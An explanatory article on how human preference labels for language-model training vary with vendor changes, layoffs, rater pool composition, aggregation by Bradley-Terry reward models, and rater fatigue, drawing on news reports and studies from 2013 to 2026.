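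In June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. On 16 June, Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*, reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, intended to keep working with Scale, while Google, Microsoft and xAI were reportedly trying to distance themselves. Three days later, Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, reported that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale too.

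OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had begun to wind down its work with Scale before Meta's investment, because it needed more specialized data than Scale could provide. Scale declined to comment on OpenAI's decision. Its general counsel wrote in a blog post that the company wouldn't share other customers' confidential information with Meta, according to *OpenAI drops Scale AI as a data provider following Meta deal*. Some of Scale's competitors reported a rush of interest from developers looking for a "neutral" vendor.

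Google was Scale's largest customer, accounting for $150 million of its $870 million revenue in 2024, or about 17%. According to Verdict, Google planned to leave and had started talks with other vendors to take over the work.

In July, Scale cut 200 full-time employees, about 14% of its staff, and said it would stop working with 500 of its thousands of contractors. OODA Loop's *Scale AI to Cut 14% of Staff Following Meta Investment* quotes the company as saying it was "streamlining our data business to help us move faster". TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* reported that Scale also planned to hire in other areas and told Business Insider it was still well funded.

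OpenAI's spokesperson said that Scale supplied only a small fraction of its data, so leaving Scale probably had little direct effect on OpenAI's training. A move as large as Google's could matter more. As Lambert describes it, changing vendors requires new instructions and another calibration period, which produces more early labels that have to be thrown away, and the new raters may also judge differently from the old ones. There is no public evidence that any model got better or worse because its developer left Scale.

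### Layoffs and pay cuts

In August 2025, more than 200 contractors who evaluated Google's AI products, most of them at GlobalLogic, lost their jobs without warning, Goreja reported in Business Standard, citing a WIRED investigation. Some heard that their project was in a "ramp-down", according to Tom's Hardware, while others suspected the company was punishing them for complaining about pay and conditions. Other AI companies, including xAI and Meta, had dropped hundreds of contractors in the preceding months, according to the same article.

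The effect of the layoffs on Google's supply of judgements is unclear. Someone who works with GlobalLogic raters estimated that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors (The Nation, 2025). If that is right, the 200 people laid off were less than 2% of the total, though they could have been a large share of the workers on any one project. GlobalLogic declined to comment for the article.

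Google also disputes that such work trains its models. A spokesperson told the Guardian that quality raters' feedback helps the company measure how well its systems work but doesn't "directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, losing these raters would affect how Google tests its models but not the training labels. It could still affect training indirectly, because developers use test results to decide what to fix next. WIRED reported that the job also included rewriting answers, and the public record doesn't show what Google did with the rewrites.

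A larger disruption came at Mercor on 11 November 2025, when the company told contractors that a project called Musen was ending because of "project scope changes", according to *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025). It then offered them places on a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21. *AI Companies Are Treating Their Workers Like Human Garbage* (Wilkins) cites Business Insider's reporting that Musen was work for Meta and employed about 5,000 people at its peak. One contractor who accepted the new terms said the work was functionally the same.

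The offer emails cited steadier work and a higher cap on weekly hours as reasons for the lower rate. At $16 an hour, a rater has to work 31% more hours to earn what Musen paid, so someone who used to work 30 hours a week would need to work more than 39. The change therefore favours people who can work long weeks and gives those with better options a reason to leave. Musen's workers did some kind of data labelling, but it is unclear how much of it was comparing a model's answers.

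Katya's first project at Mercor was paused after she had worked on it for two days, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She was next offered a job scoring conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be practising their English in Malaysia and Vietnam. She would judge how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was right, which is much closer to preference labelling than her first job was. The offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an introductory video call 45 minutes after signing. Afraid that this job would disappear like the last one, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

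One worker's story shows how a vendor can staff a project within an hour, and why people who have just lost a job might start rating with very little preparation and keep going when they are tired. A single story can't show how often this happens.

### Spam, shared accounts and chatbots

The crudest shortcut some raters take is spam, which means choosing answers without reading them. Anthropic banned a small number of MTurk workers for very low-quality data, though Bai and colleagues don't say whether they were cheating or just bad at the job.

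Raters can also share an account. A lawyer might pass the interview and then let a cousin do the rating for part of the fee. The developer would pay for legal expertise and not get it. Its records would also attribute two people's choices to one rater, which would make any estimate of that rater's reliability misleading. There seem to be no public figures on how common this is in preference labelling.

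In 2026, Mercor's leadership accused an early employee who managed a project for Anthropic of embezzling funds, according to Gazetteer SF. The article links this to Mercor's weak internal controls during its rapid growth. Mercor replied that it had expanded its teams and processes as it grew, like any fast-growing business. The accusation is about payments, so it isn't evidence that the labels were bad.

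Raters can now avoid the work by asking a chatbot which answer is better and copying its choice. Paying by the hour doesn't prevent this, because they can still bill for the time they would have spent comparing the answers. According to The Lowdown Blog, Mercor requires time-tracking software partly to stop contractors from using AI to critique AI, and has caught some of them doing it. Those cases don't show how common the practice is.

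The well-known estimates of chatbot use among crowdworkers date from 2023 and come from a task in which people summarized texts, so they can't be applied to preference labels in 2026. Chatbots are far better now, which makes them more tempting, but many vendors have started to monitor their workers' screens. Chatbot use is also harder to detect from a preference label, because a label is a single click, without the telltale phrases a chatbot's summary may contain. There appears to be no published measurement from 2025 or 2026 of how many supposedly human preference labels come from chatbots.

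If a large share of raters use chatbots, some developers are paying human prices for AI feedback, from a model they didn't choose and with instructions they haven't seen. Raters who consult the same chatbot would also pass its preferences on to the reward model, whereas random clicks from spammers favour neither answer on average. These raters would agree with one another unusually often, so a developer that checks quality by comparing raters could mistake them for its best people.

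## When the group of raters changes

Raters leave a project when a vendor cuts jobs or pay, or when the developer changes vendors. If their replacements have different tastes, the labels change, even though every individual would still make the same choices as before.

Suppose raters are comparing a direct answer with a more cautious one. Group X prefers the direct answer 70% of the time and group Y prefers it 35% of the time. The rater pool is the set of people whose labels enter a round, with each person's share of the work. If group X does 80% of the work and group Y does 20%, the direct answer wins

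0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 35% = 63%

of the comparisons. If the next pool is 40% X and 60% Y, the direct answer wins 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 35% = 49%, and the cautious answer becomes the favourite. The size of the change is the share of work that moved from one group to the other (40%) times the difference between the groups (35 points), or 14 points. The direct answer loses its majority once group X does less than about 43% of the work.

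In the Bradley-Terry model, the change of pool moves the direct answer from 0.53 points ahead to 0.04 points behind. Training can magnify this shift. With the penalty β at 0.05, the best policy for the first pool would multiply the starting odds of the direct answer by about 42,000, while the best policy for the second pool would cut those odds by more than half.

Developers usually refit the reward model to old and new labels together, which delays the effect of a change in raters. After three rounds with the first pool and one round of the same size with the second, the direct answer still wins 59.5% of all comparisons. The new pool has more influence if batches grow, as they did for Llama 2, or if the developer trains mainly on recent labels, as Meta did for Llama 3's policy.

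The developer could tell from the labels only that direct answers had become less popular. The policy might have become worse at writing them, or the raters might have changed their minds. Measuring agreement between raters wouldn't show which had happened, because two raters picked at random would agree on this pair 53% of the time in the first pool and 50% in the second.

### A few people give most of the labels

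One person's departure matters more when a few people do most of the labeling. Anthropic's 20 or so most prolific raters produced about 80% of its early data. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, count 115 raters in the released version. If the same split held there, each of the 20 gave about 4% of the labels on average, and each of the other 95 gave about 0.2%. A sample of preferences this uneven is about as informative as one from 31 people who each give the same number of labels.

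Replacing one of the 20 raters with someone who picks the direct answer 35 percentage points less often would lower the direct answer's overall win rate by 1.4 points. Replacing five of them would lower it by 7.

OpenAI used about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, for InstructGPT, a 2022 model that it trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that a small team made it easier to stay in close contact with people doing the task full time. To save money, they collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons. A small pool can therefore be sensible, but it makes the data depend heavily on who is in it.

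Some newer public datasets divide the work among more raters. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, with a median of 67 per person.

### Anthropic's changing pool

The group of raters changed during Anthropic's 2022 project. Bai and colleagues thought the quality of the raters had probably improved over that time, and warned that this made it harder to judge their online phase.

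The caveat also applies to their controlled test, in which labels from all three stages produced a better policy than the same number from the first stage alone. Different people may have produced the two sets of labels, and if the later raters were better, some of the advantage may have come from them rather than from the fresher answers. The people who judged the two policies may also have resembled the later raters more than the earlier ones, which would favour a policy trained partly on the later raters' choices. Bai and colleagues didn't measure how much the pool of raters had improved, so we don't know whether either effect occurred or how large it was.

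Bai and colleagues ran into a similar problem when comparing models. The gaps between some models' scores were smaller than in an earlier Anthropic experiment. The main difference between the experiments was how the models sampled words, but Bai and colleagues said that a change in the pool of raters, and raters coming to expect better answers, might also have contributed.

### OpenAI's test with separate raters

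Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI checked whether people outside the training pool would also like InstructGPT. They hired a separate set of raters from the same vendors, who produced none of the training data and didn't take the screening test that the training raters had passed. The new raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was built from, about as often as the training raters did. This is good evidence that InstructGPT hadn't merely learned the quirks of its 40 training raters.

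Ouyang and colleagues also reported that the training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the separate raters 77.3% of the time, so screening was evidently not necessary for this level of agreement. These figures measure agreement only within each group, and two groups can each agree internally while preferring opposite answers. In the invented example, two members of group X would agree 58% of the time and two members of group Y 54.5% of the time, although the groups have different favourites.

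Another of their experiments measured how well preferences carried over from some raters to others. They split the training raters into five groups, fitted reward models to the labels of four groups, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of choices by raters in the held-out group and 72.4% by raters whose labels they were fitted to. Random guessing would get 50%, so about seven eighths of the advantage over guessing carried over to new raters.

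These raters were similar in many ways, though. Most of the training raters spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI also tended to turn away applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. The comparison with GPT-3 was also easy, since raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues called the test preliminary and wanted more research on broader groups of raters and on prompts where people disagree. The test suggests that replacing some raters with others from the same vendors does little harm, but it is much weaker evidence about moving the work to another country or profession.

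### A stricter reviewer at an AI interviewer

The clearest measurement of a changing rater pool comes from *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026). The study examined Zara, an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and other remote work. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews in 14 batches. They checked nine aspects of each interview, such as delays, interruptions, audio quality and conversation structure, and Zhang and Esposito averaged the nine scores into an index.

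Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch, working alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored roughly half of each batch. A third reviewer scored only 47 recordings in a single batch. On recordings from the same batches, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. Batch alone explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

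B's arrival hid an improvement in the agent. The raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. After Zhang and Esposito corrected for the reviewers, the trend was 0.102 a month, and the smoothed index rose by 0.53 standard deviations from the end of March to 10 August. A's scores alone, which need no such correction, rose by 0.124 a month.

Their formula separates the two effects. Between two batches,

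change in average score = change in the agent + Σ (new share - old share) × severity + noise

The sum is over reviewers. Each reviewer's share is the fraction of the batch they scored. Severity is how harshly they score compared with other reviewers judging the same items, and a lower number means harsher. With A as the reference, A's severity is 0 and B's is -0.79.

A scored the whole 9 May batch. On 10 August, B scored 112 of the 260 recordings, or 43%. The change in reviewers therefore shifted the raw average by 0.43 × (-0.79), or -0.34. This cancelled out most of the 0.48 rise in the corrected score over the same period, so the raw average rose by only 0.13. (The figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

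Zhang and Esposito could make this correction only because A and B had both scored recordings from the same batches. The correction assumes that the gap between A and B is constant, which is only roughly true, since it ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across batches. It also doesn't account for changes in who was interviewed. Software and engineering roles went from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and from June fewer applicants came through referrals. Support tickets complaining about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which is some independent evidence that the agent really improved.

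These are scores for single recordings, not preference labels, and the study didn't measure the effect of training a model on them. A rater who takes a point off everything lowers these scores, but would still prefer the same answer in a comparison because both answers lose a point.

However, B's harshness varied with what was being rated. B's scores were 1.40 standard deviations lower than A's for delays but only 0.13 lower for conversation structure, and B was less likely than A to report a critical failure. This uneven harshness doesn't cancel out when B compares two interviews. If B had to choose between a slow, well-organized interview and a quick, muddled one, B's dislike of delays would count in favour of the quick one. Giving B more of the work would therefore shift the preference labels too, although we can't tell by how much from the 0.79 figure.

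### Which differences between raters matter

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the widest surveys of raters. It collected 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. People chose their own topics and scored the answers, and the researchers ranked the models by those scores. The rankings depended on who gave the scores. Google's palm-2 ranked four places lower among people in the United States than it did overall. One of Meta's Llama models ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, and one of Mistral's models ranked seven places higher in Africa.

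Preferences also depended on the topic. The model zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in ordinary ones, while claude-2 showed the opposite pattern. Part of a difference in preferences between two countries could therefore come from what people there chose to discuss. But preferences differed even when people asked nearly the same thing, as when seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists.

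Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everybody. They drew panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from representative samples in Britain and the United States, identified each panel's favourite model, and checked how the wider population rated it. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a worse model. All-male panels tended to pick models that suited other people less well. Panels of 100 white Americans picked models that suited the whole population at least as well as those picked by representative panels of the same size, but suited non-white people less well.

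This experiment was about choosing between finished models, so it doesn't show how training on such a panel's labels would change a policy. PRISM also steered many conversations towards values and controversial topics, where people presumably disagree most.

Raters' age may matter more than the characteristics that get most attention. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compare 28 models on topics of their own choice. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain, it came second and tenth in the same age groups. The researchers work for Prolific, a company that recruits participants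 for studies, so they have a commercial interest in showing that recruitment matters, but they have released the data, so others can check the results.

Nationality is harder to assess. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on answers to an international survey of values. It identified which of five countries a person came from 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But people within a country also differ a great deal. Zhang and colleagues showed answers reflecting different values to nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. In every country, a substantial number preferred each of the main combinations of values. A classifier can combine many small differences between countries to identify where someone is from, even if people within each country disagree. *PLURAL* is also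 weaker evidence about raters, because it uses survey answers and preference labels that language models generated from those answers.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that such differences reach a trained model. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. The researchers then used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, and repeated this with seven small and medium-sized models.

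The models trained on ratings from liberals scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than those trained on ratings from conservatives. Models trained on white and Black participants' ratings differed by 4.7 points on the same measure, and models trained on women's and men's ratings differed by 3.4 points on toxicity. These effects are modest, given that the researchers replaced an entire group with a contrasting one. Differences were also easier to find because the test used a contentious subject and answers from a model without safety filters. Replacing only some of the raters would probably have less effect, at least on these measures.

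How the researchers combined the ratings mattered as well. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote.

Raters within each group often disagreed too. Ali and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa, and found values between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity within each group they compared. Balancing a pool by age, sex and politics therefore leaves a lot of variation between individuals.

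One rater in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) preferred reasoning models 70% to 80% of the time on most criteria, while another preferred them only 36.7% of the time overall. The two differed about as much as groups X and Y. Agreement across the raters was barely above chance, with an average alpha of 0.07. The paper attributes this mainly to raters weighting the criteria differently when choosing a favourite, not to careless mistakes. If one of these two did 4% of the labelling, replacing them with the other could matter more than a small change in the pool's demographics.

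### What one reward model learns from mixed groups

A standard reward model receives the prompt and the answers but not the rater's identity. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The paper proves that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks the answers by Borda count if it has unlimited data and every pair of answers is compared equally often. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others.

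Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone follows their ranking without error. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most raters prefer A to B.

A ranks first only if group X makes up more than two thirds of the pool. If the data contained only A and B, more than half would be enough. So the effect of a change in the pool depends on which other answers the raters see, and in live collection those answers change as the policy changes.

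Borda count also ignores how much the choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and are mildly annoyed by information about Pell Grants, which help students from poorer families pay for college. The minority who need the grants find this information very valuable. If 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, the reward model will favour leaving it out, because each comparison counts equally regardless of how much the rater needs the grant.

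More labels of the same kind won't necessarily solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also proved that mixing raters is harmless under certain conditions. If differences between people act like independent random noise with the same distribution for every answer, the reward model will normally rank the answers by average benefit. The Pell Grant example violates this condition, because people differ much more about the value of that information than about the value of a typical answer.

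Giving each rater a reliability multiplier doesn't solve the problem either. A positive multiplier can shrink the gap between two answers' scores but can't reverse their order. If the shared scores favour the direct answer, group Y looks like an unreliable version of group X, when it has a different preference. Liu and colleagues describe more flexible models that either let reliability vary with the context or give the reward model information about the rater. A developer can use the second kind only if that information has been kept.

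Siththaranjan and colleagues also fitted reward models to Anthropic's helpfulness labels, to its harmlessness labels, and to both combined without indicating which standard applied. They then tested the reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into helping with something harmful. A reward model fitted only to the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of cases, compared with 52.4% for one fitted only to the helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one fitted to both. These differences came from the instructions, not from the raters' own values. But new raters could change the labels in a similar way if they read the same instructions as putting more weight on helpfulness.

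Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with three answers, group X could falsely rank C above B, which would lower B's average from 70% to 40% and leave A in first place with 60%. There is little reason to think paid raters often do this, since they may not know whose model they are training, but a group that cared about the outcome might try.

### When the mix matters less

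People broadly agree about many prompts. For example, hardly anyone who understands the washing advice wants to shrink the jumper. If group X prefers the cold-water answer 90% of the time and group Y prefers it 80% of the time, any mixture of the two groups will also prefer it. Changing the mixture can only move the score gap between 2.20 and 1.39. The favourite can change only if the groups are on opposite sides of 50%.

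There is good evidence of such agreement. In *TaP* (2025), people and AI judges agreed on close to 80% of 300 randomly chosen comparisons, and on as many as 90% in one case. Petrova and colleagues found large shifts between age groups, but also a clear overall winner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Much of the remaining disagreement may be noise. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement caused by mistakes or unclear instructions from disagreement caused by people's beliefs and experience. Replacing a careful rater with an equally careful one shouldn't change the first kind much.

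This makes the mix of raters a minor concern for many factual and practical prompts. It is a bigger concern for prompts on which raters disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined such cases in two datasets and found disagreements about how to format an answer, creative requests that came down to taste, and which of two refusals was better. A developer has to settle all of these, and the choices affect many conversations. Even a clear favourite can leave many people dissatisfied. In Kirk and colleagues' American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice among the four they saw.

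The mix of raters also matters more when two answers are close in quality, which happens more often as the policy improves. Nearly everyone rejects a plainly wrong answer, but the choice between two good ones depends more on the rater's taste. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* compared strong models of similar quality, which may be why its raters agreed so little.

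But new raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues found that current models mostly give answers reflecting secular values and self-expression. When they drew four answers from the same model, 60% to 80% of the sets contained none that reflected traditional values, or none that put security first. In their training experiments, an AI judge chose whichever answer better fitted a given set of values. With ordinary sampling, the trained models barely moved towards those values. When they instead asked the model to write four answers reflecting diverse values, the trained models fitted the target values better than the original did in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. If a developer brings in raters with very different values but shows them two nearly identical answers, their labels may hardly differ from their predecessors' labels.

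## Fatigue and effort within a working session

Even when the rater pool stays the same, a rater's labels can change during a single session. People tend to blame fatigue, but they use that word for several different things.

A rater whose attention lapses sometimes misses half an answer and picks more or less at random, which makes the labels noisier without favouring one kind of answer. A tired or hurried rater may also fall back on a shortcut, such as picking the longer answer or the one on the left instead of weighing both. Survey researchers call this satisficing (doing just enough to get by). Unlike random picks, a habit of picking the longer answer can train the reward model to score longer answers higher. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that time pressure can push raters towards superficial features.

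Raters also speed up as they learn the instructions and the interface, even when they aren't tired. A vendor that measures only time could mistake this for carelessness. Emotional strain is a separate problem. A rater who has spent the morning reading about self-harm may still read every word but want something different from an answer.

### Signs in the data

The table shows how each of these would probably affect a session's labels, assuming the interface shuffles which answer appears on the left.

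| | Response times | Runs of choices on the same side | Same choice when a pair comes back | Agreement with other raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses of attention | Erratic | Little change | Less often | Falls |
| Choosing by position | Shorter | Longer | Less often | Falls |
| Choosing by length | Shorter | Little change | As often, or more | Steady, or rises |
| Practice | Shorter, then level | No change | No change | No change |
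| Emotional strain | Unclear | No change | Less often, if the rater's state has changed | Steady, if others feel the same |

Short response times fit three of the five rows, so speed alone doesn't show whether a rater is practised or careless. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), a study of how the design of a labelling task changes the labels, suggests recording mouse movements as well.

A rater's habit of picking one side shows up in runs of identical choices only if it is concentrated in time. When the sides are shuffled, a careful rater's runs of "left" or "right" average two choices. If a rater clicks left without reading on a scattered fifth of comparisons, that average rises only to 2.08, but they choose left 60% of the time overall, which is easier to notice. Clicking left for ten minutes straight produces one very long run.

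Showing raters the same pair twice is a more general test, but raters are inconsistent to begin with. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters who saw a pair again after three days preferred the same answer 68% of the time, and only 74% of the time (34 of 46 pairs) when they had first called one answer "much better". If a tired rater guessed on a tenth of comparisons, the 68% would fall to about 65%. A developer would need roughly 3,000 repeated pairs from the start of sessions and another 3,000 from the end to detect that drop reliably. Raters can also remember their first choice when a pair is repeated within the same session.

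### A direct test on preference ratings

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) looked for these effects in preference data in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, which they say nobody had done before. They recruited 106 people in the United States at $12 an hour and analysed the 94 who passed an attention check. About half read the answers and half listened to them in a synthetic voice. The researchers asked each person to judge 20 pairs of answers from the PRISM conversations. Participants scored each answer from 1 to 100, on a slider that hid the number, and then chose a favourite or declared a tie.

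Average scores stayed stable from the first pair to the last, while the raters got faster. With about every six comparisons (one standard deviation of trial number), the time per comparison fell by roughly 16% for readers and 8.6% for listeners. If that rate held throughout, readers spent about 43% less time on their last comparison than on their first. Listeners had less room to speed up, because they had to play each answer in full at least once. Broukhim and colleagues interpret the faster work and stable scores as practice rather than declining effort.

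The result is a little less clear for people who read the answers. The estimated trend over the whole session was a rise of about three points out of 100 for readers and almost exactly zero for listeners, though this difference was well within chance. When the researchers later reanalysed subsets of the prompts, only readers showed a nominally significant trend.

Stable average scores also don't rule out several kinds of fatigue. A tired rater could start scoring at random around their usual average, or start giving longer answers a few extra points and shorter ones a few less, without changing that average. The single attention check came at the beginning of the session, so it couldn't catch anyone who stopped paying attention later. A better test would be whether answer length affected scores more as the session went on. Length mattered overall, especially for readers, who gave an answer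 about five extra points for each standard deviation of length.

A follow-up experiment shows how easily disengaged raters can go unnoticed. Broukhim and colleagues had 22 people listen to the earlier conversation as well as the answers, all in one voice. Ten of them (45%) gave nearly the same score to everything, with a standard deviation below 10 points. In a similar group that heard a different voice for each speaker, only 9% did so. Speed did go with poor data in this experiment. When the researchers split the 22 by speed, the faster half's scores showed no detectable difference between answers, while the slower half's scores looked normal. The researchers couldn't tell whether the single voice had made people lose interest or the result was due to chance in the sample.

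### Why half an hour can't represent a day

The text sessions lasted 27 minutes on average and the audio sessions 47. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that sessions of up to an hour are viable, which is longer than most of the sessions they observed. At the readers' average pace of 79 seconds per comparison, a reader would make about 365 comparisons in an eight-hour day, so the experiment covered roughly the first 5% of a day's work.

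That first stretch may also be unusual. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) found that people's labelling times dropped over roughly their first 25 tweets. It used only the first 50 labels from each person, partly because the later ones showed possible signs of fatigue. Comparing two chatbot answers takes longer than labelling a tweet, so the warm-up may last for a different number of items. But a test with 20 comparisons could easily end while improvement from practice is still masking any decline. People can also concentrate for half an hour when they know the end is near, so a short test is weak evidence of how they would perform in the sixth hour of a shift.

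Surveys have the same limit. In the experiments in *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments*, respondents made up to 30 choices between profiles described by lists of attributes. Low-effort answering increased detectably, but only by a small amount. These choices resemble preference labels in form, so the finding suggests that people can make a few dozen labels with little loss of effort, but it doesn't show whether they could go on to make hundreds more.

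Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, reports that the quality of preference labels fell by 0.08 an hour when raters had to choose one of two answers, and by 0.03 an hour when they could express support, opposition and hesitation on sliders. Each group had only five raters, and Du doesn't say how long the sessions were. Du also doesn't define the quality measure, so the rates aren't usable. If 0.08 meant eight percentage points of accuracy, a rater who started at 90% would be guessing after five hours.

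*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) simulated raters whose performance got 2% or 4% worse with fatigue, and found that a system that accounted for their mood and tiredness assigned work with fewer errors. The 2% and 4% were assumptions, so the result doesn't show how much fatigue affects real raters.

### Three raters, seven batches

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed the same people for much longer and found a large decline. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labeled the tone of 3,565 tweets. After training on 65 tweets, they worked separately through seven batches of 500 between March and May. The software recorded the time of every label.

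Agreement, measured with a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. Runs of identical labels averaged 1.4 to 1.5 tweets during training and 1.7 to 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clearest for two of the three students, who also produced more runs of five or more identical labels from the fifth batch on. Abdulmumin and colleagues call this autopilot.

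The longer runs of identical labels look like the clearest evidence of raters losing focus, but they have another possible explanation. An attentive rater labelling tweets in random order would produce runs averaging about 1.6 with the mix of labels in the final dataset, and about 1.85 with a mix of 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive. Longer runs could therefore come from a batch with more neutral tweets, or from a student who had moved the line between neutral and negative, which was the subject of most disagreements.

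Labelling speed was a poor guide to agreement between the students. The typical gap between labels shrank from about 20 seconds to under nine, but the biggest speed-up came between the first and second batches, while agreement remained high. Speed had already levelled off when agreement collapsed in the fifth batch. The students also took about as long on tweets they agreed on as on those they disagreed on.

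How close together in time the raters labelled the same tweet mattered much more. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 for the 2,148 where more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time have similar energy levels and a similar understanding of borderline cases. The students may also have discussed difficult tweets, although they couldn't see each other's labels.

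These explanations are hard to separate. The students labelled the early batches close together and the later ones further apart, with an average gap of more than 20 days for the last batch. The fifth batch coincided with tests and coursework deadlines. A student could have been tired from studying, rushed, out of practice after a break, or less interested in the project, and each of these would lower agreement. The decline also built up over weeks, so it doesn't measure change within a single shift.

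### Crowdworkers who stayed accurate

Evidence from much larger groups suggests the opposite. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed three image-labelling jobs on MTurk that lasted between three and nine months. Workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked whether other people's questions and answers were right. The study looked at workers who had completed at least 100 tasks, and judged accuracy by majority vote.

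Accuracy hardly changed between the beginning and end of workers' time on the job. It fell from 97.9% to 96.6% for the 657 people writing descriptions and from 88.4% to 87.5% for the 128 writing questions, and it rose from 88.1% to 89.0% for the 177 checkers. With practice, the checkers also cut their time per item from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4.

In the same data, about 7% of the people writing descriptions, and 2% of those writing questions, drifted into stock phrases that were true of almost any picture. Their work still counted as correct, so the accuracy scores didn't reflect these shortcuts. A preference label contains even less detail, so a similar habit would be harder to detect.

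Hata and colleagues also tested whether workers do only as much as they must. They randomly assigned 1,134 people to image-checking tasks that required either 96% or 70% accuracy on easy test questions. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in every group, so workers with the lenient standard didn't reduce their effort. Those with the strict standard tended to leave. Of the 267 who needed 96% and could see their own scores, 200 stopped after falling below that level.

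Hata and colleagues suggest that accuracy stayed stable partly because MTurk workers can stop when they feel tired. The findings may therefore apply less well to people working for a data vendor, where a tired rater may keep going to meet an hourly quota or for fear of losing the project. The analysis also included only workers who reached 100 tasks, and those who got bored or did badly were less likely to get that far.

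Measuring accuracy from a person's first task to their last also hides daily patterns. If workers got worse each evening and recovered overnight, the long-run average would still be flat. The study is therefore good evidence against a steady decline over months on simple tasks with right answers, but much weaker evidence about the end of a long shift. Neither this study nor the Setswana study involved choosing between two chatbot answers, which takes more reading and often has no right answer.

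### Breaks

If fatigue lowered quality within a session, short breaks should restore some of it. Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013) tested this on MTurk in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, using queues of at least an hour's work. Workers rated Wikipedia articles, decided whether two database entries described the same thing, or identified the subject of an image. Some occasionally got a comic to read, some got a small gambling game played with their earnings, and the rest got no breaks. Each of the nine combinations of task and break condition had 30 people, for a total of 270 submissions.

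Breaks with comics and breaks with a game both kept people rating Wikipedia articles for longer. The fitted model implies that people who saw comics completed more than four times as many tasks as those without breaks. Comics also kept people matching entries for longer, but the game had no clear effect on that task. On the quick image task, the game made people quit sooner. Accuracy and speed improved slightly with breaks, but the improvements could be due to chance.

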